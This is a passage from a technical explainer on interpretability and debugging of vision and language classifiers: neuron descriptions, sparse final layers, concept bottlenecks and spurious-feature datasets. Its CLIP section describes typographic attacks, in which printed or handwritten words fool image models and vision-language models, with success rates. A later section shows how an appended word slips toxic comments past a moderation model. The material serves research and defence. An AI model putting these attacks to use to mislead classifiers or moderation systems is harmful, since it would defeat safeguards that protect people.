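The first term is high if a person would probably describe these regions with d. The second term, weighted by λ, lowers the score of descriptions that people give to many different neurons, such as "objects". MILAN's descriptions agreed with people's better than Mu and Andreas's formulas did, but it made some odd mistakes, such as describing a neuron for brass instruments and other yellow and green things as "noodle dishes".

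Hernandez and colleagues then used the descriptions to repair a classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 58.8 percent on test images with a random class name in the corner, compared with 69.9 percent without the misleading names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while deleting neurons chosen in the same way from all neurons raised it by less than one point. The descriptions therefore helped locate neurons that mattered, but deleting them recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The researchers had used the misleading images to decide how many neurons to delete, and without them the gain was 3.1 points.

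### How CLIP classifies an image

Hernandez and colleagues planted this flaw to imitate one that researchers had already found in OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder learned from internet images and captions to give an image and its own caption similar embeddings, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones.

CLIP doesn't need a fixed list of classes. A user writes a label for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the label whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled training images for the task. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the score of label k as

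logit_k = xᵀ W t_k / (‖x‖ ‖t_k‖)

Here, x contains the activations of the image encoder's penultimate layer, t_k is the embedding of the label and W is a fixed matrix. For a given label, W t_k is a list of weights, one per neuron. Apart from the scaling, each neuron contributes to the score as it would in an ordinary classifier's final layer, but the label's wording determines its weight.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

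Goh and colleagues examined these neurons using feature visualisation, the images that activated them most, and pictures of written words. Many of the neurons, which they called multimodal, responded to one subject in several forms. A "Spider-Man" neuron responded to spiders, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". They judged 76 percent of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later reported similar neurons in a language model trained only on text and then connected to an image encoder. Changing these neurons' activations could remove concepts from the model's captions.

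Another neuron responded both to piggy banks and to written dollar signs, so writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog should raise the score for "piggy bank". The team also had clues besides the neurons. The paper credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read, and with proposing attacks of this kind once the team found that it used text to classify images.

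The researchers first tried this "typographic attack" by hand, sticking wrong labels on everyday objects. The model classified an apple with a paper label saying "iPod" as an iPod. To measure how often the attack works, they printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same positions and font. They counted a success only if the intended class became the top answer and hadn't been the top answer before. These measurements used a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features, which classified 74.2 percent of the unaltered photographs correctly.

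| Intended class | Printed text | How they found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Searching class names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The text changed 7 to 8 percent of the pixels. Covering that much of a photograph would rarely make "waste container" the top answer, so the results are good evidence that CLIP was using the words. The best attack succeeded 97 percent of the time, but the spread in the table shows that a neuron's name can suggest an attack without predicting how well it will work. Trying short class names one after another, which requires no knowledge of neurons, also found effective attacks.

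Inspecting single neurons can also miss concepts that a network represents. OpenAI researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that a direction or some more complicated structure represented the city.

### Do newer models still have the flaw?

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object stood beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They made a clean copy of each photograph by covering the writing with the colour of the note. The models had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Across 99 CLIP-like models, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

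Larger vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model and can answer questions, varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row, which chose the written word about twice as often as the object. The larger LLaVA's language model seems to compensate for much of this, but size is not the only factor, since a 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. Among the CLIP-type models, size made no clear difference, but training data did. One architecture scored from 68 to 92 percent depending on its training dataset.

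The flaw had therefore become small in the best models of 2024 and 2025, at least on this simple two-way choice. But developers still build CLIP encoders into other systems. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), for example, studies written-word attacks on household robots.

### Removing the ability to read

Newer CLIP encoders are mostly transformers. They divide an image into patches and add an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and becomes the image's embedding. Components called attention heads determine how much the class token takes from each patch. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that pass on written words. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. They then went through the heads from the highest share to the lowest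 and switched off a head's input to the class token if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images would have fallen by one percentage point.

The method switched off at most about a tenth of the attention heads. It raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading words by up to 22 points, and it also worked on photographs of real handwritten labels. Hufe and colleagues then tried it on a CLIP-based model for diagnosing skin lesions. Adding misleading text to the images had lowered that model's accuracy by up to 22 points, and the method recovered up to 19.

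Later methods find the heads without labelled images. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, split each head's output into sparse features and check how similar the images are that activate each feature. Similar pictures activate a feature for Siamese cats, whereas pictures that share little besides a piece of text activate a feature for that text. Suppressing the heads with the least similar images raised average accuracy on one set of real attacks from 55.1 to 69.9 percent across five CLIP models, compared with 66.1 percent for *Dyslexify*, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.0 point. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced that loss to 0.2 points, with 67.7 percent accuracy on the attacks.

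Larger vision-language models are harder to repair because they usually use all the image patches, so protecting the class token isn't enough. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), the same group silenced the text-reading heads for every patch and reported substantial gains on questions about images with misleading text. But a general assistant has to read signs and documents, so this kind of repair suits a skin-lesion classifier better.

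### How accurate are the names?

Mu and Andreas named neurons from the top 0.5 percent of their activations, and MILAN uses only 15 images. A name that fits these cases may not fit the weaker activations, which are far more common and also contribute to the class scores. For example, Goh and colleagues sorted more than 400 images that activated an "East Africa" neuron to different degrees, without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but the medium ones seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity, a more worrying association that someone who looked only at the top images would have missed.

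This objection matters less for designing attacks than for explaining ordinary decisions. An attacker only needs to know what activates the neuron strongly. A developer who wants to know why the network misjudged a particular photograph, or what will change if they delete the neuron, also needs to know what activates it weakly.

Researchers disagree about how to grade a neuron's description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends measuring how well the description matches the neuron's activations, rather than comparing it with a single "correct" description, because many neurons respond to several concepts or to patterns that have no name. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) asked crowdworkers to judge five of the best description methods. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of giving it one name, was the clear winner.

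A sensible-sounding name can also be too broad. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose descriptions and scores them by how strongly they activate the neuron. For one neuron, "hen" scored 1.48 and "feather boa" 1.36, but the obvious summary, "feathers", scored only 0.26.

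## Reducing the final layer to a few features per class

Even if every neuron had an accurate name, a developer would have too much to read. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each class score is the sum of 2,048 contributions, most of them small. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the network's features but refitted its final layer so that each class depends on only a few of them. They used these refitted layers to find a bias that an earlier repair had reversed instead of removing, and to trace individual errors to single features.

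### Why the weights are spread out

Ordinary training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero. It also usually includes a small penalty on the squares of the weights, which favors spreading weight across similar neurons. Suppose two neurons respond to bird feeders in the same way, and the "hummingbird" score needs a total weight of 2 from them. Weights of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while weights of 2 and 0 give 2² + 0² = 4, so the penalty is lower when both neurons are used. When thousands of neurons partly overlap in what they respond to, the evidence for a class can be spread across hundreds of weights, none of which matters much alone.

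A penalty on the absolute values of the weights doesn't have this preference, because 1 + 1 and 2 + 0 cost the same. It also sets small weights to exactly zero. Wong and colleagues used the elastic net, a method from statistics that combines the two penalties. For a linear model that predicts a number y, it chooses the weights β and a constant β_0 that

minimise (1/2N) ‖Xβ + β_0 − y‖² + λ [(1 − α) ½‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁]

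X has a row for each of the N training examples and a column for each feature, with each column rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. In a classifier, the usual classification loss replaces the squared error.

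The effect is easiest to see with a single feature. If its best weight without a penalty would be b, the elastic net changes it to

β = sign(b) × max(|b| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

Wong and colleagues set α to 0.99. If λα is 0.1, a weight of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.7, but a weight of 0.05 becomes zero. The squared penalty appears only in the denominator, so it can shrink a weight but never make it zero. It is useful because it encourages strongly correlated features to enter the model together.

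The researchers began with a λ large enough to make every weight zero, then lowered it in 100 steps, starting each fit from the previous solution. This produced a series of layers, from one that used no features to one in which every class used almost every feature. Standard software took almost 13 hours to do this for 50,000 images, so they wrote a solver that took 33 minutes for the same images and about six hours for all of ImageNet. From each series, they chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out training data was within 5 percent of the best. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough for good accuracy.

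### What the smaller layer costs

The standard ImageNet model lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Wong and colleagues also tested each layer with only its largest weights (ten per class for images and five for text) and without them.

| Model | Dense, all | Dense, largest only | Dense, without largest | Sparse, all | Sparse, largest only | Sparse, without largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
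| ImageNet, standard | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| ImageNet, wider network | 77.07% | 72.42% | 48.75% | 73.48% | 73.45% | 0.91% |
| Ten types of scene | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
| Film reviews | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 55.35% | 57.87% | 82.47% | 82.33% | 50.00% |

Inspecting only the largest features of a dense layer can be misleading. On the film reviews, a model using only the dense layer's five largest features does little better than guessing, while the remaining features classify the reviews almost perfectly well by themselves. In contrast, the sparse layer's predictions depend entirely on its five largest features.

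The contrast isn't always this strong. In the wider ImageNet network, the dense layer's ten largest features alone gave 72.42 percent accuracy. In the scene classifier, the ten largest features matched the full layer, but the remaining features nearly matched it too. The full layer therefore contained much more evidence than was needed for classification, and explaining a decision with ten features gives only one of several possible explanations. Making the layer sparse also reduced the scene classifier's accuracy by 5.9 points, the largest drop among the networks.

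### Can people predict the model from its features?

A short list of features is useful only if people can use it to predict what the model will do. Wong and colleagues tested this with online workers, using a robust ResNet-50 because its feature visualisations are easier to recognise. Its sparse layer used about 39 features per class.

For each task, the researchers picked a class and showed visualisations of five features that the layer used for it, along with their weights. They chose the five at random from the features whose weights were more than 5 percent of the class's largest weight. The workers didn't know the name of the class. They saw three photographs, each with a different probability of belonging to the class according to the model, and chose the one that best matched the features. Their answer was correct if they chose the photograph with the highest probability.

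People chose correctly in 63 percent of the tasks with the sparse layer and 36 percent with the dense layer. Guessing would give 33 percent. In some tasks, the photograph the model scored highest for the class did not show that class. People still chose it 57 percent of the time with the sparse layer, so they were doing more than recognising the object and finding its picture.

Five features are about an eighth of those the sparse layer used for a typical class, but a much smaller share of the 2,048 that the dense layer used. The dense layer's poor result therefore shows that a person learns little from five of its features, which is what matters to someone with limited time. A person who studied a hundred of them might still do better.

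### A repaired classifier that was still biased

Wong and colleagues then examined two versions of the language model BERT that classify Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. Other researchers had found that one, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of nationalities, religions and sexual identities as evidence of toxicity. To measure this bias, they needed comments labelled with the group each one mentioned. The second model, Debiased-BERT, was trained to reduce the bias.

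To interpret a feature, Wong and colleagues used LIME, fitting a simple linear model to estimate how much each word in a sentence raises or lowers the feature's activation. They averaged each word's effect over all the sentences containing it and put the 30 most influential words in a word cloud.

In the sparse version of Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27 percent of the word clouds for features that indicated toxicity. The known bias was therefore visible without any labels for identity groups. In the dense layer, identity words made up only 7.5 percent of the words for the ten largest features, so the same inspection might have missed the bias.

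In Debiased-BERT, the repair had reversed the bias. Identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43 percent of the word clouds for features that indicated a harmless comment. A moderation system with this flaw could let an abusive comment through because it mentions a religion.

The researchers tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse model had classified correctly. The model then classified 74.4 percent of the altered sentences as non-toxic, compared with 62.2 percent for the original Debiased-BERT, which has a dense layer.

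These figures may overstate the effect of the added words. In the published examples, the toxicity score started just above the threshold of 0.5, and in one it fell only from 0.52 to 0.49. If many sentences start that close, a small change in score can flip them. Adding a neutral word as a control would have shown how much any odd ending changes the score. The researchers also chose sentences that the sparse model classified correctly, so the original model may have misclassified some of them before the change. But if the sentences came from the main test set, those errors can't explain most of the 62.2 percent. Half the comments in that set were toxic and the original model was 91.61 percent accurate, so it missed at most 17 percent of the toxic ones.

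### Finding spurious patterns in photographs

Wong and colleagues chose image features that the final layer used for two classes. For each feature, they showed workers three photographs from each class that strongly activated it. Using two classes made it less likely that the photographs had the object itself in common. The workers described the common pattern and said whether it was part of each object or its surroundings.

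They found a common pattern in 20 percent more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one. They also judged a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns to be spurious. The researchers used the descriptions to edit photographs by hand. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse model predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". The original model made the same mistake in some cases. The edited photographs were selected examples, so they don't show how often such edits work.

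### Tracing an error to one feature

With a linear final layer, a developer can also start from a mistake and look for the feature behind it. If the model predicts class p instead of the correct class l, feature j favours the wrong answer by

γ_j = w_pj z_j − w_lj z_j

Apart from the class constants, these differences add up to the gap between the two logits. In the earlier example of a bee on a feeder, the feeder contributes 4.5 − 0.6 = 3.9 towards "hummingbird", and the stripes contribute −0.75 − 3.0 = −3.75. The gap is only 0.15, which is why removing the feeder feature reversed the decision.

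Wong and colleagues found that setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30 percent of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet. For the robust model, setting the feature with the largest γ to zero corrected 26 percent of errors, or 5,673 images. Finding this feature requires the correct label, so developers can use the method to diagnose known errors but not to correct new ones once the model is in use.

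The correction alone doesn't prove that the feature was at fault. When two classes are nearly tied, removing any feature that slightly favours the wrong one will change the answer. So the researchers tested whether people could see the feature's pattern in the photograph. They sampled 1,330 of the 5,673 images and showed each with two feature visualisations, without naming the classes. One was of the feature that most favoured the correct class, and the other was of either the feature suspected of causing the error or, as a control, a random feature.

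Workers said that the feature behind the error matched the photograph in 71 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for a random feature. In 60 percent of cases, they thought it matched better than the feature for the correct class. The model therefore usually detected something that was in the photograph, but gave it too much weight for the wrong class. This suggests that changing the training data could help. For an error involving maracas and red tips, Wong and colleagues suggest adding photographs of maracas without red tips.

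Shared features also help explain which classes the model confuses, since it tended to make more errors between pairs with more features in common. For example, "pier" and "suspension bridge" shared several features, and the robust model confused them 16 percent of the time in one direction and 24 percent in the other.

### Does the original model have the same flaws?

A developer usually wants to debug the model already in use, but refitting its final layer creates a new, sparse model. The two models compute the same features but can weight them very differently. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that retraining only the final layer, on a small dataset in which backgrounds didn't predict the class, greatly reduced image classifiers' reliance on backgrounds. Since a flaw can depend on the final layer's weights, one found in the sparse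 model may not exist in the original.

Some flaws probably carry over, however, because Wong and colleagues refitted the layer on data with the same correlations, so the same shortcuts were still useful. The toxicity test supports this, since "christianity" misled the original model nearly as often as the sparse one. Wong and colleagues also compared the models on film reviews, replacing a word that activated a feature with one that had the opposite effect on that feature, such as "marvel" with "failure". This reversed the sparse model's answer 73 percent of the time and the dense model's 52 percent. But replacing "marvel" with "failure" changes the meaning of a review, so a good classifier should change its answer too. The experiment tests whether the word clouds describe what the model uses, and it doesn't expose a weakness.

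A flaw found in the sparse layer is therefore worth testing on the original. A flaw missing from the sparse layer is harder to catch, because the original may rely on a spurious feature that the sparse layer has dropped. Suppose the two feeder neurons from the earlier example differ slightly and the elastic net keeps only one. A developer who deletes that neuron from the original network will leave the other in place. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by analysing the existing final layer without refitting it.

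Another solution is to deploy the sparse model itself. The list then includes every feature that affects a class score, and the only loss is in accuracy. For Debiased-BERT, accuracy fell from 91.61 to 87.59 percent.

### Five features per class

Thirty features are still a lot to keep in mind, and Wong and colleagues' method loses accuracy with far fewer. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) limited it to an average of five features per ImageNet class, and its accuracy was 58.0 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for the dense model. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports a better trade-off with a different kind of layer, which reached 75.7 percent accuracy using 0.24 percent of the weights.

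Norrenbrock and colleagues reached 74.2 percent by changing the features as well. Their method selects 50 of the network's 2,048 features and assigns exactly five to each class. It looks for features that correlate with their classes and differ from each other. It then retrains the network with these assignments fixed, so that the features adapt to them. Each assigned feature has a weight of 1, so a class score is the sum of five activations. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts this design to visual foundation models, which are large image models trained for general use.

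With so few features, a developer can predict some errors before seeing them. The model represented "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" with four shared features and one that differed, which responded to the head. It should therefore struggle with a Doberman whose head is out of view, and it did classify such a photograph as a Rottweiler. However, the objection about new models applies more strongly to this method, because the retrained network doesn't share even its features with the original.

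A short list can also contain features with several meanings. If 1,000 classes each use five features from a total of 50, each feature serves 100 classes on average. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model on a mixture of bird species and car models and found that the model used some features for both.

To separate a feature's meanings, they recorded which neurons in earlier layers were active for each training image that activated the feature. They reduced each record to one number, grouped the numbers into clusters and assigned each class to the clusters where its images fell. This separated birds from cars in every mixed feature. They also compared the models on ImageNet, where each model had to list enough classes for each image to include the correct one 88 percent of the time. After the split, the lists were about a third shorter, because fewer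 unrelated classes received points from a shared feature.

### Layers of named concepts

Another way to make a short list readable is to build the model from named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts such as "hooked beak", then computes the class from those predictions alone. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which makes the features sparse instead of the weights, to extract concepts from an existing network. GPT-4.1 named each concept and labelled up to 1,000 images for it. The researchers then trained a layer to predict these labels and used Wong and colleagues' solver to connect the concepts to the classes.

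Sparsity was measured by the number of concepts needed to account for 95 percent of the total size of the contributions to a class score. With an average of five such concepts, the model scored 72.18 percent on ImageNet, compared with 76.15 percent for the original network. In one skin-lesion image, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted a basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis.

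As with a neuron, this correction doesn't confirm the concept's name. De Santis and colleagues tested how much the names mattered by replacing them with random words before labelling the images. On a dataset of birds, the random words worked about as well as the real concepts once the model used ten or more per decision. The concept values must have carried information about the class that had nothing to do with their names, a problem called leakage. Using fewer concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. A black box also still predicts the concepts, even though the final layer that uses them is easy to read.

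To test whether a developer can repair such a model by deleting the bad concepts, Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to remove spurious concepts from two kinds of model, one using concepts described in words and the other using typical image patches. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The table gives accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

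| Treatment | Concepts in words | Image patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Removing concepts | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Removing, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Removing, then CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Removing concepts without retraining made the model whose concepts are expressed in words worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this happened because the model had only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied so heavily on the background that it neglected the birds. With ordinary retraining, the model learned new shortcuts. After people removed "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake", the retrained model used "water" instead.

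Their own method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to reweight the training images. An image's weight is how often its background and bird would occur together if the labels were shuffled, divided by how often they actually do. Suppose there are 100 water birds, 95 of them on water, and 100 land birds, 95 of them on land. Shuffling would put about 50 water birds on land instead of 5, so each of those 5 images gets a weight of about 10. Each water bird on water gets a weight of about 0.53. With land birds weighted the same way, the background no longer predicts the label. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into the images with low weights, then retrains the model.

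The improvement for the model whose concepts are expressed in words varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points across six people's sessions. CBDebug also treats a deleted concept as spurious for every class, so it isn't suited to concepts that are part of one class but only background for another.

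## Labelling the neurons of an adversarially trained ImageNet model

Wong and colleagues made a classifier easier to interpret by replacing its final layer, which also changed the model they were studying. Other researchers leave the classifier unchanged and inspect the neurons of a second, robust network, which they use as detectors for visual patterns such as water or dog collars. They then test how well the classifier does on images where a pattern is present, absent or covered in noise.

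### Finding where errors concentrate

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, began with the classifier's errors. Their tool, Barlow, works as follows:

1. It groups images by their true class, to study the ones the classifier misses, or by their predicted class, to study false alarms.
2. It runs each image through a robust ResNet-50 and records the activations of the penultimate layer.
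3. It keeps the 20 neurons with the highest mutual information with the classifier's failures. Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the classifier is wrong.
4. It fits a decision tree of at most three levels to predict the failures. Each level splits the images by whether one neuron's activation is above or below a threshold.
5. It reports the final groups, or leaves, in which errors are unusually common.

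A leaf's error rate is the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong, and its error coverage is the share of all errors that fall in it. A leaf with just three images, all misclassified, would have an error rate of 100 percent but would contain very few of the errors, so the researchers rank leaves by the product of the two numbers.

A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9 percent of the purses in ImageNet's training set. Barlow split the purses by the activation of a neuron that responds to buckles. The group with low activation had an error rate of 41.8 percent and contained 64 percent of the errors. It follows that this group held about 47 percent of the purses, and that the error rate among the rest was about 21 percent. When the network predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 20.9 percent of the time overall but 31.8 percent of the time when a neuron that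 responds to dog collars had low activation.

A collar is a spurious feature because it isn't part of a dog. A buckle is part of many purses, but the researchers call it "overemphasized" because the network seems to make little use of the rest of the purse. But the tree shows only a correlation. Purses without a visible buckle may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as an unusual shape or angle.

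When images were grouped by true class, Barlow's three-level trees had a leaf with an error rate at least 10 points above average and at least 20 percent of the errors for 90 percent of classes. Trees with a single split had such a leaf for 60 percent. Barlow chooses the thresholds and measures the error rates on the same images, which favours deeper trees, so some of these leaves might have lower error rates on new photographs.

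The researchers also tested whether people could interpret the neurons. Online workers rated over 800 of 1,200 neurons as fairly easy to describe and were fairly confident in their descriptions, but they didn't always agree with each other. For one neuron that the paper lists as easy, the descriptions included "glowing faces", "tube or human" and "monkey-like".

Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each used Barlow to examine two groups of images in one-hour sessions. All of them could describe the pattern in at least one group, and ten could do so in both. One noticed that the model seemed to use a hair detector to recognise seat belts. Another saw it using the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas. The participants most often proposed collecting more data. They did not carry out their proposals, and the study had no comparison group working without Barlow. The study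 therefore shows that engineers can use these trees to form ideas about a model's errors, but not that the ideas lead to better models.

Singla and Feizi also point out that Barlow can't detect a classifier's reliance on the wrong feature if that reliance causes no failures in the dataset. For example, a classifier might recognise every hummingbird in the dataset, but only because each one is at a feeder. Every neuron's mutual information with failure would then be zero, so Barlow would not reveal the problem.

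### Asking people what is part of the object

For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi therefore chose neurons by their average contribution to a class, without considering errors. They took the top five neurons of a robust ResNet-50 for each of 232 classes, which they chose from those on which a standard and a robust network had the highest or lowest accuracy.

Five online workers reviewed each of the 1,160 pairs of class and neuron. Out of the images the robust network assigned to the class, they saw the five that most activated the neuron, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to amplify the pattern that activated it. They also saw a definition of the class and three example photographs. The workers decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three chose a separate object or the background, the researchers labelled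 the neuron spurious for that class.

In an early trial, the researchers defined "spurious" by asking workers whether the object would keep its label if the feature were removed. Workers then called limbs spurious for "dog", because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. The researchers later changed the wording, but some votes were still close. In a later round of labelling, workers judged a neuron for mountains spurious for "Alpine ibex" by three votes to two.

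The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than among the top three, so inspecting more than five per class would probably reveal more of them.

Singla and Feizi extended these labels, without further inspection, to the 65 training images in each class that most activated the neuron, about 5 percent of the class. Workers compared heatmaps for the five highest and five lowest activations among the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, most workers agreed that the heatmaps focused on the same thing. This suggests that each neuron responds to a consistent pattern, although the comparison didn't test whether the original judgement of "core" or "spurious" was right. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images, with masks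 marking the core and spurious regions.

### Adding noise to the background or the object

The masks make it possible to test any classifier, including one whose neurons nobody has inspected. If x is an image and m is a mask with values from 0 to 1, the altered image is

x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here, z is random Gaussian noise, ⊙ multiplies the noise at each pixel by the mask, and σ sets the noise's strength. If noise in a region lowers accuracy, the classifier probably uses that region. Singla and Feizi preferred noise to black patches because a black patch can make an image look unlike the training images, and that alone might make the classifier fail.

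The main example is "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4 percent of the unaltered training images correctly. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 to the region for any spurious feature, such as water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding it to the region for any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. Each test used 65 images, so these drops correspond to 27 and 3 images.

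Spurious regions are often large stretches of background, so they receive more noise in total than a bird's head does. The researchers also tried stronger noise on the core regions, so that the average total was about the same for both kinds of region. The table compares one core and one spurious feature for each of five bird classes.

| Class | Drop, core region, σ = 0.25 | Drop, core region, matched noise | Drop, spurious region, σ = 0.25 |
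|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 4.6 | 16.9 | 46.2 |
| Ostrich | 0.0 | 6.2 | 20.0 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| Coucal | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |

Singla and Feizi report similar trends after this adjustment. That is true for the drake and the ostrich, but the order reverses for the other three birds. There is therefore good evidence that the network depends on water to recognise drakes. Singla and Feizi also count 34 classes in which noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. They used the unmatched noise for this count, so the count is probably too high.

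Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks hardly distinguish between the two kinds of region.

### A larger dataset and a corrected test

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs, 630 were spurious, across 357 classes. It also extended each label to 260 images instead of 65. The neurons still responded to a consistent pattern in 96.5 percent of core cases, but in only 86.8 percent of spurious ones.

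They also found flaws in the earlier noise test. It had measured core and spurious regions on different sets of images, and the masks could overlap, so noise meant for the background sometimes covered the object too. In the new test, they used the same images for both measurements, enlarged the core masks slightly and treated everything outside them as non-core. They then calculated a score called relative core sensitivity:

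RCS = (a_C − a_S) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

a_C is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, a_S is the accuracy with noise on it, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, which makes it fairer to compare networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. For example, accuracies of 70 and 50 percent give 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A positive score means that the classifier depends more on the core region.

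Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, so both distinguished between the regions on this test. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way got 52.0 percent right with noise outside the core region but only 12.1 percent with noise on it. The earlier finding that networks hardly distinguish the two regions was therefore probably due largely to the design of the earlier test.

The masks can also help train a better classifier. The researchers added noise outside the core regions during training and penalised the network for being sensitive to changes there. Accuracy with noise outside the core region rose from 52.0 to 63.9 percent, with no loss on ordinary images. Accuracy with noise on the core region fell from 12.1 to 9.0 percent, which suggests that the network had come to depend more on the object and had not simply become used to noise.

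### Ranking images by their spurious content

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used the same 5,000 labels without altering any images. They scored how strongly each image displays the spurious features of its class:

spuriosity(x) = average over the spurious neurons i of (r_i(x) − μ_i) / s_i

r_i(x) is neuron i's activation for image x, and μ_i and s_i are the mean and standard deviation of its activations across the class. An otter in rippling water has a high score, and an otter on land has a low one. The researchers define a classifier's "spurious gap" as its accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

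All 89 models tested did worse on the low-scoring images, by 10 to 30 points on average. This test avoids the unnatural look of noisy images, but an otter on land may also be smaller or partly hidden, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the water.

The choice of test can change the conclusion. In the noise test, zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of the 42 models. In the ranking test, zero-shot CLIP models did better on low-scoring images than their accuracy on high-scoring ones predicted, and by a wider margin than any other kind of model. Wang and colleagues argue that adding noise isn't a fair way to compare such different models, because only some of them were trained on noisy images.

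In 15.7 percent of classes, the models did worse when the spurious features were present. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower for high-scoring images, which tend to show the rest of the car. Car bodies are spurious for "car wheel" but core for several classes of car, so the models predict one of those classes instead. Overall, 63.8 percent of the spurious features were core for another class.

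Some of these apparent errors are problems with the labels. For the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80 percent of the high-scoring validation images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8 percent of the low-scoring ones. A classifier that predicts "car" for a photograph of a whole car is hardly wrong, even if the official label is "car wheel".

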